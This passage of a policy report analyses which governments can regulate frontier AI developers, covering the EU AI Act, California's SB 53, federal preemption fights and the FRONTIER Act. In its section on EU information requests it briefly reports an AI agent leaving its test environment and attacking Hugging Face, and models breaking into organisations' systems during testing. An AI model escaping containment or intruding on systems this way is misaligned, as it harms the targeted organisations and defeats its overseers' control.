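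When an American downloads an open-weight model, the United States has authority over that person and over any American website that hosts the file. The download gives it very little authority over the developer, who may have no staff, customers or money in the country. If Congress banned the model, the developer would lose some users but could otherwise continue as before.

### Models that stay inside the company

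The difference between home-country regulation and market-access regulation is clearest when a company uses its model only internally. If the company works in California, American law can cover the model even if no one outside the company ever sees it. A country whose only connection to the company is its market has no sale on which to impose conditions.

Developers already use most important models internally before releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. He also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found in early 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. So far, customers have mostly received the same models later.

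A developer could also keep a model to itself permanently. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that uses its model to make money on the financial markets. It could also use the model to design a better model, and that one to design the next, without offering any of them to customers. Market-access rules would become less useful as these internal uses became more valuable relative to sales.

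### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

Most of the leading AI developers that sell in the European Union are foreign, so the EU is a good test of how much a large market can do. Article 2 of its AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. For AI systems, which combine a model with the software that lets people use it, the article also covers providers that put a system into service in the EU, organisations located there that use one, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

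Whether the Act covers internal use is an open question, and Pistillo considers both sides. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". But Article 2 applies the "putting into service" test only to systems, and a general-purpose model must be placed on the market. Pistillo's best argument for coverage relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. Under the recital, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. Engineers normally use an internal model through a coding tool or something similar, so on this reading the Act would cover most internal models.

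The same recital also supports the opposite view, because it exempts a model that a company uses for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The exemption would probably cover a model that sorts the office's maintenance requests, but arguably not one that designs the company's next commercial model, because the product depends on it. A company's lawyers would probably raise this exemption first, though Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote.

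The Act also has two exceptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, a term it does not define. Pistillo borrows a definition from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions (less than one tonne of a substance a year) from research aimed at products. By analogy, a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it would be exempt, but a model that makes the company's chips run more efficiently would not. He admits that scale may be a poor guide, since some scientific research, such as that at the Large Hadron Collider, is done on a very large scale.

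Even on the broadest reading, the Act requires some connection to the EU, such as the company's European staff using the system or receiving its output. To avoid that connection, a developer could run its best model in California and keep the model and its results away from its European offices. Yew and colleagues describe subtler arrangements, in which a person outside the EU reads the AI's output and passes on only a decision. Recital 22 is meant to prevent some of this by covering output that the company intends for use in the EU. But if a model only helps engineers in California, the company can plausibly deny that intention. The Act would still cover the next model if the company sold it in Europe, but not necessarily the internal model that designed it.

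The EU has more influence over a model that its developer does plan to sell there. A provider has to tell the European Commission as soon as it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It also has to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, which include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice on how to do this. Pistillo notes that the Code applies throughout the model's life, including before release.

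Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request information, evaluate a model, demand safety measures, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with an annual turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

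The Commission first used these powers within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said that questions about safety went to around 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data went to around 20. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the requests are legally binding and that the Commission can evaluate the models itself if the answers are insufficient.

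Regulating market access can cover foreign developers that home-country regulation would miss. If OpenAI and a Chinese developer both sell in Europe, the European Commission can put the same questions to both, whereas an American law based on nationality would cover only OpenAI. Congress could also reach the Chinese developer, but only by regulating access to the US market, as the EU does with its own.

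The requests followed two incidents that began during companies' own tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent left its test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing. Article 2(8) may exclude such testing from the Act if the company has not yet released the model or put it to use.

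### What being in the United States adds

Any government with a large market can make developers meet conditions for access to it, and those conditions could even cover internal models. The EU could amend its AI Act so that a company may sell models in Europe only if it follows certain rules for every model it has. The company would comply as long as its European sales were worth more to it than avoiding the rules. Otherwise it could leave the European market, and the EU could no longer threaten to block its sales. The Commission would also struggle to check compliance, because its inspectors can't enter a data centre in Virginia unless the company or the US government lets them in.

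A developer with its staff and chips in the United States would have to obey US law even if it stopped serving American customers. If Congress authorized it, officials could inspect a model during training, question engineers under oath, and ask a court to halt a training run before anyone outside the company had used the model. To escape US law, the developer would have to move abroad, and the US government could use its export powers to obstruct the move.

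This extra authority matters most for models that the developer never intends to sell, and least for those it plans to sell in Europe, since the EU can already demand much of the same information about them. But a federal law that applied only on release would have no effect on models that are never released, even if every frontier developer were in California. California's law avoids this gap by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

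## California law, federal law and which of them binds

California passed the first American statute written for frontier AI safety, and Congress has yet to pass one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Whether California can also bind a developer in Texas depends on how far the Constitution lets one state regulate a national industry, and on whether Congress lets the state laws stand.

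### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has two tiers, according to the full text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies that a federal draft with the same revenue threshold would cover, so SB 53 presumably covers all five.

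A large frontier developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework must explain, among other things, which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased weights.

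Under SB 53, the company decides what its framework contains. The law doesn't oblige it to lower a danger threshold that it has set very high. If it finds a safeguard too expensive, it can rewrite the framework and publish a justification within 30 days. But breaking a promise is illegal while that promise remains in the framework. The law therefore lets a court enforce promises that the leading developers had mostly made voluntarily.

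A developer also has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. The company doesn't have to publish a report for a model it uses only internally, but its framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses, the company must also send a confidential summary of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Officials can therefore learn about the dangers of an unreleased model, but only through the company's own summary. SB 53 does not let them test the model or stop its training.

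Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company might have nothing to report if a foreign government copied its weights without hurting anyone.

Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only against large frontier developers. The penalties go up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of that size. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish transparency reports, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they don't. Whistleblower protections apply to both tiers, and employees can enforce those in court themselves.

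In 2024 the California legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. SB 53 kept a compute threshold but replaced most of the direct safety requirements with disclosure requirements. Two California measures from September 2026 deal with outside checks on AI companies, SB 813 with independent verification organisations and AB 1405 with AI auditors.

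### Whether a developer needs a link to California

SB 53's definitions do not mention California. They define a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a sufficiently large model, regardless of where that person is or where the training took place. Read literally, the law would require a company in Austin or Hangzhou to send quarterly summaries to California's government, even if the company had never had a customer or an employee in the state.

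A court would probably not read SB 53 as covering every frontier developer in the world. California's courts presume that a state statute doesn't apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied the state's overtime rules to visiting employees for the days they worked in California, but refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to overtime they had worked in other states. A court could similarly apply SB 53 only to developers that have some connection with California, such as an office or customers. SB 53 makes this easier because it allows a court to strike out one application and keep the rest.

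New York's RAISE Act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That includes nearly any model available to New Yorkers, but not one that a company builds and uses only in California. From 1 January 2027, the act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws to require third-party audits. Without such audits, California relies on what a company chooses to report about itself. An auditor with access to the company's records could notice that it had stopped following its framework.

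A developer that sells nationwide would probably find it simplest to follow the strictest of the three rules on each point. One state can therefore influence how a company behaves everywhere, even if its law covers only models with a local connection. That influence doesn't extend to internal models, which nobody sells in New York or Illinois. For those, the most important state law is that of the state where the company works, which at present is usually California.

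### The Commerce Clause objection

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not interfere too much with that commerce, even if Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. A company challenging SB 53 could argue that the law discriminates against other states, burdens interstate commerce too heavily, or controls conduct outside California.

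A state may almost never favour its own businesses over those of other states. In 2005, for example, the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York laws that let local wineries ship wine directly to customers but prevented or hindered wineries elsewhere from doing the same. SB 53 applies the same thresholds to every developer, so one in Texas has the same duties as one in San Francisco. A Texan challenger would have to show that the law protects California's own AI companies, which seems implausible because most of the companies it affects are Californian.

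Under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court strikes down even a law that treats everyone equally if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit inside the state, although the grower already had a packing plant across the border in California. To comply, the grower would have had to build a second plant for about $200,000, and the benefit to Arizona was mainly that the boxes would carry its name. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

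SB 53 mainly requires developers to write documents, follow them and report incidents. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks of this kind as an industry practice, so the added burden on a developer in San Francisco is small. The benefit, if the law works, is a lower chance that Californians die in a pandemic or a cyberattack. The burden and benefit are much the same for a Texas developer with Californian customers. The benefit to California is less certain if a developer uses its model only inside Texas, although a virus designed there could still spread to California.

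The third argument comes from *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut required beer companies to promise that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighbouring states, so a brewer that had set its Connecticut price could not freely lower its price in Massachusetts. The Supreme Court struck the law down and wrote that a state may not directly control commerce wholly outside its borders, whatever the legislature intended. Read literally, this would threaten many state laws, because companies rarely build a separate product for each state, and a rule for products sold in California often changes what a factory in Ohio does.

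*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) removed most of that threat. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. The state imports nearly all its pork, so the ban mostly affected farms in other states, such as Iowa and Minnesota. The pork producers relied on *Healy* to argue that a law is almost automatically invalid if it has a practical effect in other states. They didn't claim that California was favouring its own farmers. All nine justices rejected the producers' argument, and the majority read *Healy* as a case about price rules that protected local buyers or sellers at other states' expense.

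The justices disagreed about *Pike*. Three thought that judges can't weigh a financial cost against a moral benefit such as the welfare of pigs. Four, including two of those three, thought that the producers hadn't alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Together these views were enough to defeat the claim. But six justices would keep the *Pike* balancing test in some form, so a company could still use it to challenge SB 53. The company would need to show harm to interstate commerce as a whole, not just higher costs for its own business.

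The Court also left some limit on a state's reach. It distinguished the pork case from *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which an Illinois law had regulated share sales in other states between people with no connection to Illinois. A state that regulates such outsiders is in a much weaker position than California was with its pork rule, which applied only to meat sold in California.

For a developer in San Francisco, SB 53 is therefore probably safe from all three arguments. The company writes its framework in California, where the managers who decide whether to follow it also work. However, much of its training may take place in data centres in other states. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that California could not make its residents pay artists a royalty when they resold art in another state. A developer could compare its training run in Texas to such a sale. But the court relied on *Healy*,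 which *Ross* has since narrowed, and SB 53 mostly regulates what the company writes and publishes at headquarters.

A Texas developer with Californian customers could argue that SB 53, unlike the pork law, isn't limited to products sold in California. The state would answer that the developer does sell there, and that publishing a safety plan is less intrusive than rebuilding a barn. California would probably win that case, at least for the models the developer sells in the state. If the developer has no Californian staff or customers and uses its model only internally, California would probably lose, either because a court reads the statute narrowly or because the developer is too similar to the out-of-state parties in *Edgar*. A company could therefore escape much of SB 53 by moving its headquarters and staff out of California, but only if it gave up its Californian customers too.

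The industry objects more to having fifty state laws than to any single law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one standard that companies can follow in every state. He points to online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do so. States could also define AI products differently, and some smaller services might leave states where compliance costs too much.

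The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

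Most of those bills have little to do with frontier development, because state AI laws also cover matters such as deepfakes and hiring. The three frontier laws are fairly similar, and none regulates how a hospital or a shop uses AI, so they are unlikely to slow adoption much. SB 53 also limits conflicting rules by barring California's cities and counties from writing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and by letting state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's. The patchwork objection would be stronger if, for example, Illinois required a test that another state prohibited. Even then, the Constitution allows Congress to resolve the conflict with a national law, which is partly why courts hesitate to resolve it themselves.

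### Compelled speech

The First Amendment can also protect a company from having to publish something. Courts usually allow a government to require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product, such as a warning label. They are much stricter when the government requires a company to give an opinion on a contested subject.

In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled on two laws that required companies to file reports. The first required online services to assess how their products might harm children and report their conclusions to the state. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions about harmful content. The second law, which X challenged, required social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. The court held that this requirement probably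 violated the First Amendment too.

A developer could argue that SB 53 does the same, because whether a model creates a "catastrophic risk" is an opinion on which experts disagree. California could reply that the statute lets the company define dangerous capabilities and reach its own conclusions, and that the reports concern how its product works, not whose political speech it should remove. The company can also redact trade secrets and security details. Companies give shareholders forecasts and risk disclosures every year under securities law, though AI reports lack the long history of those disclosures.

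The outcome of a First Amendment challenge to SB 53 is harder to predict than that of a Commerce Clause challenge. Even if the First Amendment challenge succeeded, some duties might survive, such as the duty to report an incident that has already happened. Congress could fix a Commerce Clause problem by passing the same rules itself, but the First Amendment also applies to Congress, so a successful speech challenge would put similar federal disclosure rules at risk.

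### Washington's attempts to displace state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can expressly preempt state law, or a court can infer preemption when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs the federal one. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, but Congress hasn't passed a law that does.

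Republicans tried to block state AI laws in 2025. An early attempt, a ten-year moratorium in a large budget bill, failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. A later attempt to put a ban into the annual defence bill also failed. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had said in November that Republicans would try this, and President Trump publicly supported the idea, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

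Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also denies states whose AI laws officials consider "onerous" any money from a federal broadband programme that isn't needed for building networks. The whole programme is worth $42.5 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

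The executive order tells federal lawyers to ask courts to strike down state laws, and it gives states a financial reason to repeal them. The order can't itself repeal SB 53, and Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. To get SB 53 struck down, the lawyers would have to rely on a federal statute or a constitutional rule such as the dormant Commerce Clause, and their case looks weak.

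On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to invite comments on a draft policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a state law such as Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The theory builds on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under this theory, if a state makes a company alter an AI's truthful answers to avoid discrimination, the altered answers might deceive consumers. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement records an agency's view and doesn't have the force of a regulation, so a court could disregard it. The theory also fits SB 53 badly, because that law doesn't require developers to change their models' answers.

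The first real test came in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on whether the act was valid, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complains that the replacement drops important safety and testing requirements. The suits may have helped to change the law, but Colorado also had its own doubts about the act, so it's hard to know how much the suits contributed.

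The administration has also intervened against a state bill before it became law. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to bring the bill back. By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC had obtained a court ruling against a state AI law.

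### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal would impose national duties on frontier developers and, in exchange, override some state laws. It has changed twice, and reports sometimes confuse the versions.

The first was a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. It would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use them. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the freeze would also affect California's law on training data summaries and part of its law on watermarks for AI-generated content. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

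The sponsors then split the draft into several bills. They introduced the frontier safety bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Its preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the draft's but has no expiry date. Fiefia criticised the act in December for a three-year freeze, but that provision was in the June draft, not the act.

| | SB 53 | June discussion draft | July bill (H.R. 9925) |
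| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Split into separate bills | Not passed |
| Definition of a large developer | 10^26 operations and over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Frontier model and over $500 million annual revenue | 10^26 operations and, over 36 months, over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending |
| Outside checks | The company describes how it uses them | Licensed auditors every six months | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the very largest |
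| Highest ordinary civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Effect on other laws | Gives way to federal preemption | Freezes state laws on AI development for three years | Bars certain state duties in three areas, with no end date |

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles SB 53 in many places, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework, and an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for it, whereas in California the company alone decides how demanding its framework is. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, including thefts of weights and losses of control in which nobody was hurt. The loss-of-control provision would probably have covered the July incident in which an OpenAI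 agent attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 might not cover it, because nobody died and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

A third tier covers very large developers, defined as those that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation with a federal licence. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate, including for models it uses only internally. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

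The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding of imminent risk. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order could also cover models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. The Secretary still couldn't command a Chinese developer that had copied those outputs, because the order would bind only the company, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly worked with them.

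People who want the United States to set the pace of AI have in mind something much more like this emergency power than like SB 53. But it would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who wanted the restriction to last longer than 90 days would have to renew the order or ask Congress for more authority.

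The definitions leave some gaps. A developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A company that spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would not need to have a framework or hire an auditor, though it would have to report incidents and could receive an emergency order. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods made a dangerous model much cheaper to train.

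How far the bill would apply abroad is also unclear. It covers companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", but in the 1991 case about the American oil worker in Saudi Arabia, the Supreme Court considered similar language about commerce too general to extend a statute overseas.

The preemption clause, Section 9(b), would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, control their own governments' use of AI and apply general laws such as those on fraud. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

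The wording may not achieve this. "New" could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, in which case the act would displace much of SB 53. California could argue that it means only duties created after the act passed, which would leave SB 53 intact. The words "or enforce" favour the first reading, because a state enforces laws it already has. A court would probably also consider the sponsors' stated purpose, but writing that purpose into the statute would be safer.

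States might still be able to impose heavier duties that don't involve disclosure, audits or reports. If California revived SB 1047 and prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models, that rule would fall outside the three areas as Section 9 defines them. The section also mentions state laws that put no "substantive obligations" on developers regarding training or release, but only to describe which rules on *use* are safe. A company could still argue that a ban obstructs the federal system, and it might win. If it lost, the bill would have the strange result of stopping a state from requesting a safety report while allowing it to ban the model.

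Section 9 would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year before they needed a federal framework, and the verification requirement would start up to a year after the first verifier received a licence. During that first year, California could be unable to enforce its framework rule before a federal one replaced it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's whistleblower protections might survive, because they concern how a company treats its employees, which is outside the three areas.

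States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the incident reports and could sue a developer for breaking the federal rules. This would matter if the Justice Department chose not to act. But the US attorney general could stop a state's suit by suing over the same violations, even if the federal suit asked for much less.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

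A floor is easy to apply to some rules. For example, a federal deadline of 72 hours would displace California's 15 days. A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. A company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years needs a framework under California law if its model exceeds 10^26 operations, but not under the July bill, because its spending is too low. For OpenAI, however, the July bill is mostly stricter than SB 53. If courts compared the two laws as a whole, they might find SB 53 weaker and displace it, which would leave the smaller company with no framework duty. California could keep its rule for that company if courts compared the rules one at a time. The final text would need to specify which comparison to make.

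### What the election changed and what binds now

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. Lau and colleagues put these at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. A law that simply overrides stronger state rules is now much less likely. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins, so H.R. 9925 will have to be reintroduced unless it passes before then.

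But the Democrats can't pass a strict federal law by themselves either. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed one, overriding him would take two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 votes in a full Senate and 290 in a full House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Some members of both parties want such rules, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

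State legislatures may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more states and will hold 30 governorships once their new governors take office. The president can't veto a state law, though his administration can sue over it or pressure legislators, as it did in Utah. If several more states copy SB 53 closely, a developer would gain little by leaving California for one of them. Very different state laws would strengthen the industry's case for a single federal standard.

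For now, an American frontier developer has to follow SB 53 if it works in California and very probably if it sells there. SB 53 doesn't allow California to halt a training run, however dangerous the model is. From 1 January 2027, New York's law will add duties for models with a connection to that state. No federal statute yet requires a frontier developer to have a safety framework.

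## Whether a frontier developer can leave

California already has rules for frontier developers, and Congress may add its own. A company that objects to such rules can threaten to leave, which might mean moving from California to Texas, withdrawing its products from Europe, or taking the whole company out of the United States. These moves have very different costs and free the company from different laws. Only leaving the United States could free it from federal rules on how it develops models.

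### Leaving a state, a market or the country

| Departure | Law the company escapes | Law that still applies | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From California to Texas | Californian rules that depend on working in the state | Federal law, Texan law, and Californian rules on sales to Californians | Staff who refuse to move |
| From the EU market | EU rules that depend on selling or using models there | All the law of its home country | European revenue |
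| From the United States to another country | US rules that depend on being American or working in America | The new country's law, US rules on sales to Americans, US controls on chips | Possibly most of its chips, money and intellectual property |

A company can change its state of incorporation with some paperwork, but this gains it little. OpenAI is already a Delaware corporation, and California's SB 53 applies to it anyway. To escape most of the law, OpenAI would have to move its staff and give up its Californian customers. Some researchers would refuse to move, and they could take jobs at a rival that had stayed in San Francisco, because California voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

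Leaving a market is easier, because the company only has to stop selling there and can come back later. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. It returned about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. A company that leaves a market loses its revenue there but remains subject to its home country's laws. An American developer that stopped selling to Americans would still have to obey federal rules on training and internal use. A company that moved abroad completely would escape those rules, but Congress could still set conditions for its sales to Americans.

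### The threats so far

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that the company would try to comply but would "cease operations" in Europe if it couldn't. He also said he had heard that the draft was going to be "pulled back", so he may have been bargaining. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, replied that Europe's rules were not up for negotiation. Two days after the threat, Altman tweeted that OpenAI had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023), and the company still sells in Europe.

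The next warnings concerned SB 1047, the strict Californian bill of 2024. OpenAI (2024) wrote to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, but did not say that OpenAI itself would leave. The letter quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Her evidence, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), was that Meta had recently decided not to release an advanced model in Europe. But Meta had only kept one product out of a market, which is weak evidence of whether a company would move.

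Wiener called the warning a tired argument, because the bill covered companies that did business in California wherever they were based. Fortune (2024) reported that he had also amended the bill in response to the industry's criticism. Newsom then vetoed it, so nobody found out whether any company would have left.

The 2025 threat was more specific, but it was about charity law. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business, which a nonprofit controls, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. Leaving would not have solved OpenAI's problem, because California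 also supervises out-of-state nonprofits that hold assets there. Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, also carried out its own review, described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Both states allowed a revised plan in October 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he had secured a commitment that OpenAI would remain in California. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI is weaker than his statement suggests. It keeps the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California, subject to the boards' legal duties and the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI has to give 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to move either headquarters. The attorney general could use that time to go to court, but the memorandum doesn't let him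 veto the move.

No frontier developer is known to have moved to another state or country because of AI regulation, though California's SB 53 has been in force for almost a year. The nearest case is xAI, which has been owned since February 2026 by SpaceX, a company with its headquarters in Texas. But Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX would move there from California because of a state law about transgender pupils, and xAI's main research site is still in Palo Alto.

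This record doesn't show that companies would stay under much heavier rules, because the laws they have stayed under mostly require them to publish and report information, and SB 1047 never took effect. A threat to leave can also succeed without anyone moving, if lawmakers believe it and weaken the bill. It therefore matters whether a company could actually leave the country.

### What a company would have to take with it

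Redwood Research compares a frontier developer leaving the United States to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. To escape American control completely, the developer would need to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. Moving its headquarters to Paris would achieve little if it still trained its models on rented chips in Virginia, because American officials could give orders to the data centre.

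Chips are the hardest thing for a developer to move abroad. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company is sending it to itself. The president can change the list of controlled items without asking Congress. Several frontier developers also rent much of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so they couldn't ship those chips even if the regulations allowed it.

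A frontier developer that wanted to leave the US could not smuggle out enough chips. Redwood Research estimates that smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would need to move millions. Even the $2.5 billion Supermicro case would come to only about 60,000 chips, at around $40,000 per chip including its share of the server.

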